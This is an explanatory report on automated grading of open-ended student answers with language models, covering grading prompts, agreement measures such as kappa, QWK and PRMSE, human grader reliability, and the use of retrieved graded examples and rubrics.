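# Grading open-ended answers with language models: similar graded examples and revised rubrics

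## How a language model grades against a rubric, and how its accuracy is measured

Automatic grading of open-ended answers means having a computer score what students write in their own words, such as a sentence in a science quiz, an explanation of code or a mathematical proof. Such answers show more of a student's thinking than multiple choice does, but somebody has to read every one. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, trace attempts to automate this work to Project Essay Grade of 1966, which ran on an IBM 7040, used measurable stand-ins for good writing and reached correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 with human scores. For decades afterwards, building a new grading system meant training a statistical model on answers that people had already scored. With a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT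 and Claude, a teacher can instead describe the task in ordinary prose and get a score within seconds.

A student answers a question, and a written rubric lists the criteria for earning points. In this report, the grader is the language model that scores the answer, and human graders are people who do the same job. The human score is the reference score, and the grader's accuracy is how closely it matches that score. The match is often only rough. Some methods try to improve it by showing the model similar answers that people have already graded, while others revise the rubric where the model's scores differ from the human scores. Judging these methods requires knowing what goes into the prompt and how researchers measure agreement between the grader and people.

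Rubrics differ in how finely they cut. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish holistic rubrics, which call for one overall judgment, from analytic ones, which score several dimensions separately, and from atomic ones, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. A good example of the atomic kind comes from courses that teach proof by induction. Such a proof establishes a statement for every whole number by proving it for the first number or numbers (the base case), then assuming it up to some number k (the inductive hypothesis) and deriving it for k + 1 (the inductive step). The rubric has seven items:

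1. identifying the base case or cases
2. proving them
3. stating the inductive hypothesis
4. setting the bound of the inductive hypothesis
5. stating the goal of the inductive step
6. breaking down the inductive step
7. applying the inductive hypothesis

### The parts of a grading prompt

A prompt is all the text the model receives before it produces output. Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025) used the induction rubric with OpenAI's GPT-4o and printed their prompt in full in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*.

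The prompt opens with general instructions, which are the same for every course. They tell the model to act as a course instructor, list every rubric item whether or not the answer meets it, and give feedback on how to improve the answer. The rubric comes next, giving each item's number, a short description that students also see, and a longer explanation of what counts as correct. The question follows the rubric. The prompt contains no model solution, so the grader has to work out its own correct answer for comparison.

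The graded examples follow the question. Each is an earlier student's answer with the rubric items that a human grader credited to it. Zhao and colleagues use five examples, because each extra one makes the prompt longer and grading more expensive. They point out that an example with full marks can serve as the missing model solution. The new answer comes last, with a request to grade it.

A program has to read the model's output and enter a grade, so the output's format matters. Zhao and colleagues ask for JSON, a plain text format made of named fields. When the prompt includes a rubric, they also turn on structured output, a feature that forces the model's text into a fixed layout. Here the layout has a feedback field and a list of rubric items, each marked as met or not. Without this constraint, a model can invent a rubric item or leave one out. Their simpler prompt has no rubric and asks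 for a whole number from 0 to 100 with a comment, and nothing enforces the layout. Fewer than 1% of the results were malformed, and the researchers had the model grade those answers again.

The grader in *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) is also GPT-4o, but it writes out its reasoning before giving a score, which a text-matching script then extracts. This written explanation, called a rationale, is useful for revising a rubric because it may show which phrase the model misinterpreted.

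Li and colleagues also give a compact notation for the whole arrangement:

score = F<sub>θ</sub>(G ‖ a)

Here a is the student's answer, G is the rubric text, ‖ means that one text follows the other, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning changes θ, and it requires computing power and a large set of scored answers. The methods described here leave θ alone and change only the text around the answer. The prompt therefore has to supply anything specific to a course, such as what the instructor means by "justify" or how many points to deduct for a missing bound. A teacher can read a change to the prompt, undo it, and see its effect on the next answer.

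The prompt can also stay the same for every student, apart from the answer. Tian and colleagues send the model each student's work separately, always with the same test question, official rubric, sample answers at different score points and instructions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini on answers from the Massachusetts state tests, and found substantial agreement with human graders in mathematics and science and uneven agreement in English. They argue that keeping the rest of the prompt constant prevents standards from drifting over a long stack of papers. This setup does remove one cause of drift, because the model never sees the previous student's work. A system that picks new graded examples for every answer gives up some of this constancy to get examples that fit better.

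Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect a language model's grades far more than they should. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, gave ChatGPT the same third-grader's writing twice, changing only one word of the prompt to describe the author as a "White" student the first time and a "Black" student the second. The writing got 1 point out of 2 the first time and 0 the second. A single pair of outputs cannot separate prejudice from chance, since a model that samples its words at random may score the same answer differently on two runs, but either would make the score unreliable. Li and colleagues reduce the role of chance by setting the grader's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The grader is still sensitive to wording, so a revised rubric needs testing even when the revision looks like a harmless clarification.

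### From rubric items to a score

With an atomic rubric, the model makes a small decision about each item, and the grade is calculated from those decisions. Suppose a student's induction proof meets the first five of the seven items but misses the breakdown of the inductive step and the use of the hypothesis. With equal weights, as in the experiment of Zhao and colleagues, the score is 5/7, or 71.4 out of 100. An instructor who thinks the use of the hypothesis is the most important part of the proof could count that item double. The same decisions would then earn the student 5 of 8 points, or 62.5 out of 100.

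With seven equally weighted items, each wrong decision changes the grade by 14.3 points, but two wrong decisions can cancel out. If the grader credits an item that the student missed and denies one that the student met, the total still matches the reference score of 71.4, even though the student gets misleading feedback on two of the seven items. For this reason, researchers sometimes report accuracy per item alongside accuracy of the total. High per-item accuracy can still leave errors in many proofs. A grader that is right on 90% of items, with independent errors, gets all seven right on only about 48% of proofs (0.9⁷).

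### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is exact accuracy, the share of answers on which the grader's score equals the reference score. It suits yes-or-no items and short scales. It is nearly useless on a scale from 0 to 100, because if the reference score is 85, a grade of 84 counts as a failure just as a grade of 10 does.

Error measures use the size of the difference between the two scores on each answer. The mean absolute error is the average size of this difference over all answers. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference. Squaring makes large misses count for more, so a teacher who expects complaints will probably care more about the RMSE. A grader that is 10 points off on each of four answers has a mean absolute error of 10 and an RMSE of 10. Another that is exactly right on three answers and 40 points off on the fourth also has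 a mean absolute error of 10, but its RMSE is 20.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is the covariance of the two sets divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. If the reference scores are 40, 60, 80 and 100 and the grader gives 20, 40, 60 and 80, the correlation is 1 even though every student has lost 20 points. Correlation also doesn't register stretching or squeezing of the scale, which these models tend to do. Tian and colleagues cite a study by Flodén of 463 master's-level exam answers, in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave more middling scores and fewer extreme ones than the teachers did.

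Correlation and error can therefore rank the same systems in opposite orders. *Learning to Grade Short Answer Questions using Semantic Similarity Measures* (Mohler, Bunescu and Mihalcea, 2011) reports an example. It used 2,273 answers to 80 questions from a computer science course at the University of North Texas, graded from 0 to 5, now widely used as the Texas dataset. The system with the highest correlation, 0.518, had an RMSE of 0.998 points, while the system with the lowest error, 0.978, had a correlation of 0.464. Among eleven similarity measures, a crude one based on word frequency had the lowest correlation, 0.327, but an error as low as any of the others. Most students in the course had high grades, and this measure put 46% of its scores between 4 and 4.5, so it was seldom far off. For one question, the correlation was undefined because every student had received full points.

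Lopsided grades like these spoil exact accuracy too, and Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of answers on which the two scores agree. Chance agreement, p<sub>e</sub>, is the sum, over all possible scores, of the share of answers that the human graders give that score times the share that the model gives it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If 76% of answers to a question have the same score, a model that always gives that score has an accuracy of 0.76. Chance agreement is also 0.76 (1 × 0.76), so kappa is 0. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model that they trained on scored answers, had an accuracy of 0.76 and a kappa of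 0 on one question because it had learned to guess the most common score. GPT-4o with a plain prompt had nearly the same accuracy on that question, 0.75, but a kappa of 0.38.

Plain kappa still treats every disagreement alike. Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, makes a disagreement count by the square of its size:

κ<sub>w</sub> = 1 − (Σ w<sub>ij</sub> O<sub>ij</sub>) / (Σ w<sub>ij</sub> E<sub>ij</sub>), with w<sub>ij</sub> = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

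K is the number of levels on the scale. O<sub>ij</sub> is the share of answers to which the human graders gave level i and the model grader gave level j. E<sub>ij</sub> is the share expected by chance, which is how often the human graders gave level i multiplied by how often the model grader gave level j. In a set of ten answers scored 0, 1 or 2, the reference scores are four 0s, two 1s and four 2s. One grader misses two answers by a single point, giving a 1 to one of the 0s and a 1 to one of the 2s. Another grader also misses two, but gives a 2 to one of the 0s and a 0 to one of the 2s. Both have an accuracy of 0.80 and nearly the same plain kappa, but their QWK values are far apart, as the last two rows of the table show.

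| Grader | Exact accuracy | Pearson correlation | Cohen's kappa | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every answer the commonest score, which 76% of answers hold | 0.76 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Gives 20 points too little on every answer (reference scores 40, 60, 80, 100; levels 20 apart) | 0 | 1 | −0.23 | 0.71 |
| Misses two of ten answers by one point each | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Misses two of ten answers by two points each | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

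Tian and colleagues report that, by convention, a QWK above 0.70 is generally acceptable and 0.80 is the target for operational use. The grader in the second row never gives the right score, yet its QWK is above 0.70 because its misses are small compared with the spread of the reference scores. Tian and colleagues also cite several criticisms of QWK by Doewes and colleagues, including that it depends on the structure of the scale and can be low when observed agreement is high. Suppose human graders pass 95 of 100 answers, and a model also passes 95 but fails a different five. They agree on 90 answers, chance agreement is 90.5%, and kappa is slightly below zero. If the human graders had passed 50 answers and failed 50, the same number of disagreements would give a kappa of 0.80. (On a two-level scale, QWK and plain kappa are the same.) Doewes and colleagues recommend looking at the full table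 of which scores the grader gave for which reference scores, and I agree, because a single number can't replace it.

Agreement measures do not show whether a grader's errors have a pattern. *Beyond correlation* (2024) distinguishes random errors, which change when the grading is repeated, from systematic errors, which recur every time. Machine graders' errors tend to be systematic. Tian and colleagues cite a comparison by researchers at the testing organisation ETS, in which ChatGPT scored the writing of Asian American students 1.1 points lower than human graders did on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 0.9 points lower for white, Black and Hispanic students. Revising the rubric may fix systematic errors, but it won't fix random ones. For example, if a grader keeps crediting proofs that never state the bound of the hypothesis, adding a sentence to the rubric might stop it.

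The number of answers tested also limits how precise all these figures can be. A rubric tuned on a set of answers will look good on those answers, so the test has to use held-out answers, which played no part in the tuning. Li and colleagues have about 229 answers per question and hold out a fifth of them, roughly 46, so each answer changes the measured accuracy by about two percentage points. If the true accuracy is 80%, a single test of that size can easily be off by 12 points in either direction.

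### Where reference scores come from

Reference scores come from human graders, who can disagree. Usually two people score each answer independently. Li and colleagues, whose answers come from a national study of mathematics teachers' knowledge, had two experts score on a three-point scale and brought in a third to settle disputes. Mohler and colleagues instead averaged their two graders' scores. Averaging preserves some evidence of disagreement, but it can produce scores that neither grader gave, such as 4.5, so it makes little sense to measure how often a model matches them exactly. Using a third grader avoids these in-between scores, but the final score no longer shows that the first two disagreed.

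Two graduate students in computer science graded the answers in the Texas dataset, with no instructions beyond the grading scale. They gave the same grade on 57.7% of the answers, differed by one point on 22.9%, and differed by two or more points on the remaining 19%. The correlation between their grades was 0.586. Part of the disagreement arose because one grader was more generous. That grader gave the higher grade on 76.6% of the answers where they differed, and the two graders' averages were 4.43 and 3.94.

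Mohler and colleagues give the human RMSE on these data as 0.659 points. From their own count of the disagreements, the root mean square difference between the two graders is 1.32 points. Each grader's score is halfway between the other's and the average, which makes 0.66. The published figure therefore measures each grader against an average that includes that grader's own scores. A machine's scores are not part of the average, so comparing its error with 0.659 makes the human graders look more accurate than they were.

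Padó and Padó (2021), in *Determinants of grader agreement*, excluded the Texas dataset because it was inconsistent, which they suspect was due to missing grading guidelines. They analysed six other collections of short answers to find out what makes two graders disagree. They used a lenient standard, counting a disagreement only when two grades differed by at least half the available points. The rate still varied considerably. It was about 4% on answers to a quiz for United States immigrants, 10% on school test answers from the 2012 ASAP competition, and 23% on answers from a German programming course.

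In most of the collections, long answers divided human graders more than short ones, and wrong answers divided them more than right ones. Padó and Padó offer a convincing reason for the second effect. Rubrics and model solutions describe what a correct answer contains, so graders can easily recognise one by comparison. They don't list the many ways an answer can be wrong, so each grader has to improvise. The grading scale also affects agreement. If it is too coarse, no grade suits an incomplete answer, and if it is too fine, graders cannot tell neighbouring grades apart.

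The graded examples in a prompt use the same human scores that serve to measure the model's accuracy. If those scores are least reliable for wrong answers, then the examples meant to show the model how to treat wrong answers are also the least reliable.

### How high a grader can score

A common standard, which Tian and colleagues trace to Ramineni and Williamson (2013), is that a machine should agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. A machine can exceed that level of agreement. Suppose two human graders each judge a rubric item correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree with each other on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the answers. A grader that makes no errors agrees with either of them on 90%, and the remaining 10% are the human grader's errors.

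Correlation is limited in the same way. If two human graders' scores correlate at r and their errors are independent, classical test theory implies that a perfect grader's expected correlation with their average is at most √(2r / (1 + r)). For the Texas dataset, where r = 0.586, the limit is about 0.86. This assumes that the human graders' errors are random. If an error is a consistent habit, such as one person's leniency on a particular question, the model can learn it from graded examples, and the limit rises. A grader that exceeds the original limit has learned to imitate these particular people, which may or may not suit the course.

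Models sometimes agree with reference marks more closely than human graders agree with each other. In *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025), ChatGPT-4 with a few graded examples reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.93 on a question where two human experts reached 0.78 with each other. On 8 of the 12 questions, the models agreed with the course director's marks better than the two experts agreed with each other. The comparison favors the models because it sets the best-performing ones against a single pair of people. Still, the gap between 0.93 and 0.78 is wide, which suggests that human agreement is not a hard limit.

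Hardy pooled 890 QWK values from studies that had used language models on the ten ASAP questions, and found that agreement between human graders on a question did not predict how well models did on it. The estimated effect was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28, and some of the questions that people scored most consistently were the hardest for the models. This result does not support the expectation in the title of Henkel, Vanacore and Roberts (2025), *When Humans Can't Agree, Neither Can Machines*, but it does not rule it out either. Ten questions are few, and the interval leaves room for a moderate relation in either direction. The analysis also compares whole questions, so it cannot rule out that, within a question, models get wrong the answers that divide people. The models agreed with people less on reading comprehension questions than on science questions.

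Because reference scores differ in quality, figures from different datasets do not compare directly. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, showed that the quality of the human ratings strongly affects how good one and the same system appears. Their remedy is the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. It measures the grader against the true score, meaning the average that a very large number of human graders would give:

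PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against the true score) / (variance of the true score)

Nobody can observe the true score, but if two people score each answer in a set, we can estimate how much of the variation in scores is human error. If the human scores have a variance of 1.0, of which 0.2 is error, and the grader's mean squared error against them is 0.4, removing the human error leaves a mean squared error of 0.2 for the grader and a variance of 0.8 for the true scores. PRMSE is then 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75. Without the correction, it would be 1 − 0.4/1.0, or 0.60. A grader that gives every answer the average score gets 0, and a less accurate one gets a negative value. Tian and colleagues cite a value of −0.62 for language models that were given no graded examples.

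Current practice still relies on QWK and correlation, and PRMSE has no accepted thresholds, according to the ETS study *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. Padó and Padó also object that PRMSE's correction assumes human errors are random, whereas the errors in the collections they examined are concentrated in wrong answers. This is a serious problem when a grader's main job is to distinguish wrong answers from nearly right ones.

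## Retrieving similar answers that people have graded

The graded examples in a prompt can be chosen by a teacher, drawn at random, or retrieved by a program that searches the answers people have already graded for those most similar to the new answer. Researchers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), but that name covers any system that looks up text and adds it to a prompt. Some grading systems look up passages from lecture notes or curriculum standards, which give the model facts about the subject. Others look up rubrics that people wrote for similar questions and use them to draft a new one. Unlike these texts, a graded answer shows how a person graded a specific piece of student writing.

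### Finding the nearest answers

The search relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. If each list serves as the coordinates of a point, similar answers lie close together. Zhao and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Compute an embedding for every answer that a human grader has scored, and store it with the answer and its score.
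2. When a new answer arrives, compute its embedding with the same model.
3. Measure the distance from the new answer to each stored answer to the same question, and take the nearest five.
4. Put these five answers and their scores in the prompt, ahead of the new answer.

They use Euclidean distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to many dimensions:

d(x, y) = √(Σ (x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)²)

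Many other systems use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. If every embedding has length 1, the Euclidean distance d satisfies d² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y), so the search retrieves the same five answers with either measure.

The search does not use the scores. "The loop runs n times" and "the loop runs n − 1 times" share nearly all their words and will probably have similar embeddings, though only one can be right. The five retrieved answers may all have full marks, or they may have five different scores.

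### Random examples against similar ones

Zhao and colleagues compared prompts containing no graded examples, five random examples or the five nearest examples. Besides the Texas dataset, they used SAF, with about 4,500 answers to questions on communication networks, and SciEntsBank, with over 10,000 answers to almost 200 science questions. They converted all scores to percentages. They tested three OpenAI models from 2024 as graders: GPT-4 Turbo (GPT-4 in the table), GPT-4o and o1-preview, which produces a long chain of reasoning before answering. Each cell gives the root mean square error (RMSE) in percentage points, followed by the Pearson correlation.

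| Dataset | Examples in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | None | 23.30 (0.56) | 20.55 (0.64) | 20.99 (0.55) |
| Texas | Five random | 17.82 (0.74) | 14.94 (0.80) | 15.31 (0.77) |
| Texas | Five nearest | 14.79 (0.80) | 11.73 (0.88) | 13.26 (0.82) |
| SAF | None | 27.46 (0.47) | 26.80 (0.51) | 20.61 (0.72) |
| SAF | Five random | 24.09 (0.63) | 21.32 (0.72) | 16.57 (0.81) |
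| SAF | Five nearest | 22.85 (0.68) | 18.62 (0.80) | 17.48 (0.78) |
| SciEntsBank | None | 33.58 (0.55) | 31.79 (0.60) | 29.52 (0.67) |
| SciEntsBank | Five random | 30.85 (0.67) | 27.99 (0.70) | 28.44 (0.72) |
| SciEntsBank | Five nearest | 28.47 (0.71) | 25.16 (0.77) | 23.83 (0.81) |

For GPT-4o on the Texas data, the error falls from 20.55 points to 14.94 with random examples and to 11.73 with retrieved ones. More than half of the improvement therefore comes from having any graded answers to the question at all (64% on Texas, 67% on SAF and 57% on SciEntsBank). Random examples probably help by showing how generous the grading is. Most grades in the Texas course were high, and a prompt without examples doesn't contain that information. With five random examples, GPT-4o's error is already below the 16.6 points of an earlier neural network trained for the task.

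Retrieved examples beat random ones in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is o1-preview on SAF, where the RMSE was 16.57 with random examples and 17.48 with retrieved ones. The researchers ran o1-preview on a random sample of only 200 answers because it cost about ten cents and took about ten seconds per answer, compared with less than a cent and one or two seconds for GPT-4o. With 200 answers, an RMSE of 17 has a standard error of roughly 0.85 (17/√(2 × 200), if the errors follow a bell curve), so the gap of 0.91 could easily be chance. This result gives little reason to think that reasoning models do better with random examples, especially as o1-preview gained 4.6 points from retrieval on SciEntsBank.

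When Zhao and colleagues pooled the three datasets, retrieved examples had a clear advantage over random ones for GPT-4 (t = 5.21) and GPT-4o (t = 7.25), both with p below 0.001. For o1-preview, the advantage narrowly missed the 0.05 significance threshold (t = 1.94, p = 0.052). These tests treat the errors with retrieved examples and the errors with random examples as if they came from different answers, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o graded the same answers every time. A test that compared the two errors on each answer would probably have been more sensitive.

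Retrieval had more graded answers to search in this experiment than it would in a real course. To grade one answer, the program could search all the other students' graded answers to that question, about two hundred on SAF. A teacher who had already graded all of those would not need an automatic grader.

### Learning the local habits or copying the score

Similar examples can show the model how a course grades a particular kind of answer. A rubric may require students to "explain" why a data structure is fast without specifying whether "because it uses an index" counts as an explanation. If three earlier students wrote something similar and got 60, their graded answers show what the human grader decided. Random examples might not include such an answer.

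The Texas results suggest that GPT-4o picked up habits of this kind. Its correlation of 0.88 is slightly above 0.86, the limit for a grader that has not learned the human graders' habits. On the dataset's original scale of 0 to 5, its error is 0.59 points, slightly below the published 0.66 for the human graders.

GPT-4o could also have come this close by copying the scores of stored answers. Students who have seen the same slides often write nearly the same sentence. If the nearest stored answer is almost identical to the new one and has a score of 80, the model can return 80 without judging the new answer. This will often be correct, but it fails when the small difference between the two answers matters, or when the human grader got the stored answer wrong. An unusual answer has no near-duplicate, so the student who wrote it gets a less reliable grade than the rest of the class.

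One way to see how far copying alone can go is to leave out the language model. Fateen, Wang and Mine (2024), in *Beyond Scores*, did this on SAF, where each answer is labeled correct, partially correct or incorrect. Their program found the nearest graded answers and returned the most common label among them. For the search they used ColBERT, a retrieval model that keeps a separate embedding for each token (a word or piece of a word) instead of one for the whole text. For each token in the new answer, ColBERT finds the most similar token in the stored answer, then adds up these best similarities:

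score(s, d) = Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> (E<sub>s,i</sub> · E<sub>d,j</sub>)

Here s is the student's answer, d is a stored answer, and E<sub>s,i</sub> and E<sub>d,j</sub> are the embeddings of their individual tokens, scaled to length 1. Matching token by token preserves details that a single embedding for the whole answer may blur. But the sum runs only over the tokens of the student's answer, so a stored answer that makes the same points and then adds a false claim can be rated almost as similar as one without it, even though a human grader would have marked it down for the false claim.

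The table shows the share of correct labels from this vote and from four open-weight language models, each tested without examples and then with the five answers that ColBERT ranked highest. The store contained graded answers to the known questions but not to the new ones, so the examples for new questions came from answers to other questions.

| Method | Known questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
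| Most common label for every answer | 0.540 | 0.471 |
| Vote of the five nearest answers, no language model | 0.739 | 0.607 |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 0.643 | 0.755 |
| Mistral 7B, five retrieved | 0.710 | 0.760 |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 0.448 | 0.495 |
| Llama 3 8B, five retrieved | 0.742 | 0.581 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, no examples | 0.726 | 0.695 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, five retrieved | 0.702 | 0.677 |
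| Llama 3 70B, no examples | 0.691 | 0.716 |
| Llama 3 70B, five retrieved | 0.766 | 0.714 |

On known questions, the vote alone was right 73.9% of the time. The best language model with retrieved examples was right 76.6% of the time, and two of the four models did worse than the vote. Much of the accuracy of a grader with retrieved examples could therefore come from the neighbors' grades. But three of the four models had a lower RMSE than the vote on the numeric scores, so the language models did contribute something. On a scale from 0 to 1, the RMSE was 0.208 for Llama 3 70B and 0.259 for the vote.

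Zhao and colleagues did not include a vote of this kind, so we cannot tell from their results how much of GPT-4o's improvement on the Texas data came from copying. Anyone testing retrieval should run one, since it takes almost no extra work. Reporting accuracy separately for answers with and without a close neighbor would also help.

Fateen and colleagues also asked five teachers to rate the written feedback from −2 to 2. On known questions, the average accuracy rating fell from 0.91 without examples to 0.62 with three and 0.46 with five. The models tended to imitate the examples' terse comments, and many raters complained that the feedback was too short. The teachers hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.19), so the exact figures mean little. But examples that improve the scoring can apparently make the explanation less useful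 to the student.

A grading system from the following year has three models grade each answer with the help of ColBERT. Ito and Ma (2025), in *Ensemble ToT of LLMs and Its Application to Automatic Grading System*, used Llama 3 8B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x22B. The system works in these steps:

1. Each model grades a set of past answers, which shows, for example, whether it is too strict.
2. For each new answer, ColBERT picks three graded examples. If the question has appeared before, it searches only the answers to that question.
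3. Each model grades the new answer separately, using the three examples.
4. One of the models writes an imaginary debate among the three graders, taking their known tendencies into account, and ends with a single label.
5. The same model checks the result and may write a second debate.

To prevent copying, the prompt tells the graders that the examples are "not for direct comparison or labeling". It is unclear whether this instruction works, because the experiments do not test the system without it.

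On the known questions in SAF, the system graded 77.9% of 375 answers correctly. A majority vote among the three models, with the same examples, graded 77.6% correctly, so the debate added one correct grade. On new questions, the system reached 67.0% and the majority vote 63.9%. When a question is new, the system leaves the retrieved examples out of the debate to keep the model from relying too much on unrelated past answers.

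### Essays, where similarity can mislead

Similar short answers probably deserve similar scores, because a short answer may contain only one or two ideas. But similar essays can deserve different scores, because two students can discuss the same poem in much the same words while one writes well and the other badly.

Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, graded 101 school-leaving exams, each with two texts. Austrian grades run from 1 (the best) to 5 (a fail). Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B because the other three models gave too narrow a range of grades or often failed to produce usable output. Mixtral gave nearly every text a 3.

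The researchers tried several ways of choosing reference texts. One was to use the same set for every student, containing the best, an average and the worst text for the task. Another was to retrieve the texts most similar to the new one. A third was to retrieve the most similar text at each grade from 1 to 5, to encourage the model to use the whole scale.

How the reference texts were presented also mattered. The simpler arrangement put all the reference texts and their grades in the prompt together. In the other, which can be called turn-by-turn calibration, the model guessed the grade of one reference text and was given the correct grade before moving on to the next. After several rounds, it graded the student's text.

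Retrieval did badly in turn-by-turn calibration. Very good or very bad reference texts pulled the model's grades toward the latest ones it had seen, even when its initial grading had been acceptable. The fixed set gave steadier results because it always covered the same range. The paper gives no scores for the trial runs behind this finding.

When all the texts went into the same prompt, including a few similar texts did not make grading worse. Including only the most similar text gave the highest quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) for the final grade, as the table shows.

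| Reference texts for Llama 3.3 70B | QWK, final grade | Exact final grades |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 20.8% |
| Most similar one | 0.48 | 30.8% |
| Most similar four | 0.47 | 27.9% |
| Most similar seven | 0.38 | 28.3% |
| Most similar at each grade, five in all | 0.46 | 28.9% |
| Most similar at each grade, ten in all | 0.34 | 30.2% |
| Fixed best, average and worst | 0.46 | 28.0% |
| Fixed best, average and worst, turn by turn | 0.40 | 25.7% |

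The gap between 0.48 and 0.46 is too small to be meaningful with about a hundred exams and a single run for most methods. Kubesch and colleagues doubt the 0.48 because the same method did poorly on several of the separate criteria, and rounding may have improved the final-grade score by luck. Turn-by-turn calibration had a lower QWK for the final grade, but it did much better on the structure of the first text (0.49, against 0.23 when the same fixed set was given all at once). It was also the only method that got Llama to give a grade of 1.

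Only one person had graded each exam, so nobody knows how well two human graders would have agreed. Scanning errors in the texts also looked like spelling mistakes. The study does support a warning about length, since grading was worse with seven similar essays than with one, and worse with ten examples spread over the grades than with five. None of these results is good enough for real exams.

*MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also retrieves one example per score, and the method worked better there. The program grades English school essays on separate traits, such as ideas and organization. For each trait, it finds the most similar essay at each score on the scale. One copy of the model argues for the essay's strengths, another points out its weaknesses, and a third reads both arguments and the retrieved essays, then gives a score. Including a similar essay at every available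 score makes it harder for the model to copy a score, because it still has to decide which essay matches in quality.

With GPT-5 as the grader, the QWK for ideas was 0.75 on one set of essays, compared with 0.69 between human graders. For conventions, such as spelling and grammar, it was only 0.19, compared with 0.57 between human graders. Keramati and colleagues attribute the better calibration mainly to retrieval, and suggest that similar essays help less when the score depends on small surface errors. They call the method training-free, and it doesn't train the model's parameters, but it still needs essays that people have scored trait by trait.

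### Matching single steps, with models of 2026

Whole-answer similarity is also a problem in mathematics and physics, where two solutions can be nearly the same up to the step where one goes wrong. In *TeachGrade*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore retrieve single steps. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 3,829 answers from SAS-Bench, a collection of exam answers in several subjects with a human score for each step. For each of the 12 tasks, they set aside only 20 teacher-graded answers to draw examples from.

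The model grades each answer twice. In the first pass, it estimates how complete each step is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each stored step also has a completion value, which is the teacher's score divided by the highest score any stored answer got for that step. A step that earned 2 points where the best earned 4 has a value of 0.5. The program looks for stored steps with similar completion values. If the new step has an estimated completion of 0.6, the search starts with stored steps at about 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The program ranks these by the words they share with the new step, the question and the reasons for the grade, and adds at most six to the prompt for each step. In the second pass, the model grades the whole answer again without seeing its first scores, so it cannot repeat them.

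The prompt also contains general rules that a language model drew from the same 20 teacher-graded answers, such as when to give credit for correct work that follows an earlier error. Compared with a plain prompt, the full system raised the average QWK from 0.75 to 0.85 and the share of steps with exactly the right score from 54.9% to 62.7%. With Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, QWK rose by 0.04.

Graded answers still help models of 2026, but retrieval does not account for the whole gain. The competing method OpenJudge, which had the model write its own rubric from the questions without seeing any teacher's scores, already reached 0.81. TeachGrade did not have the highest QWK on 4 of the 12 tasks, although none of its competitors used graded answers. Its clearest advantage over whole-answer retrieval is that it can compare partial credit for the same kind of step, even when the rest of the solution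 differs.

Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) object to choosing examples by similarity alone. In *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, they found that nearest-neighbor selection was a weak baseline, and they argue that it misses the differences that separate one score from the next.

### What retrieval needs, and what can replace it

Retrieval needs enough graded answers to the same question. The Texas dataset has about 28 per question, so even a class of ordinary size can provide a useful set of examples, but rare mistakes may be missing from it. If 5% of students make a particular mistake, the chance that it appears among the first 10 graded answers is 40%, rising to 79% with 30 answers and over 99% with 100. A teacher who grades the first 30 answers by hand will probably cover the common mistakes, but the model will have no close example for many of the unusual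 ones.

The question also has to be the same for every student. If a course gives each student different numbers, "12 meters per second" may be right for one student and wrong for the next, so a similar answer with full marks becomes misleading. The problem is milder for the new questions in SAF, where the examples come from other questions. With those examples, only the weakest of the four models that Fateen and colleagues tested improved by more than a percentage point.

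When no answers have been graded yet, a program can retrieve course material instead. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Short Answer Grading with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chu, He and colleagues tested this in 2025 with GPT-4o-mini on three middle-school science questions. Their system, GradeRAG, searches science education standards and descriptions of what students should know at each level. It ranks the passages by a weighted sum of similarity in meaning (40%), shared words (30%) and coverage of key concepts (30%).

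When the prompt had no graded examples, the added passages raised accuracy on all nine combinations of question and criterion. With six graded examples, they raised it on five, left it unchanged on three and lowered it on one. Course material apparently helps most when the model has little other information. However, each question had only 31 to 47 answers, and accuracy makes some results look better than they are. The highest accuracy, 0.957, came with a kappa of 0, on a criterion where 44 of the 47 students had the same score.

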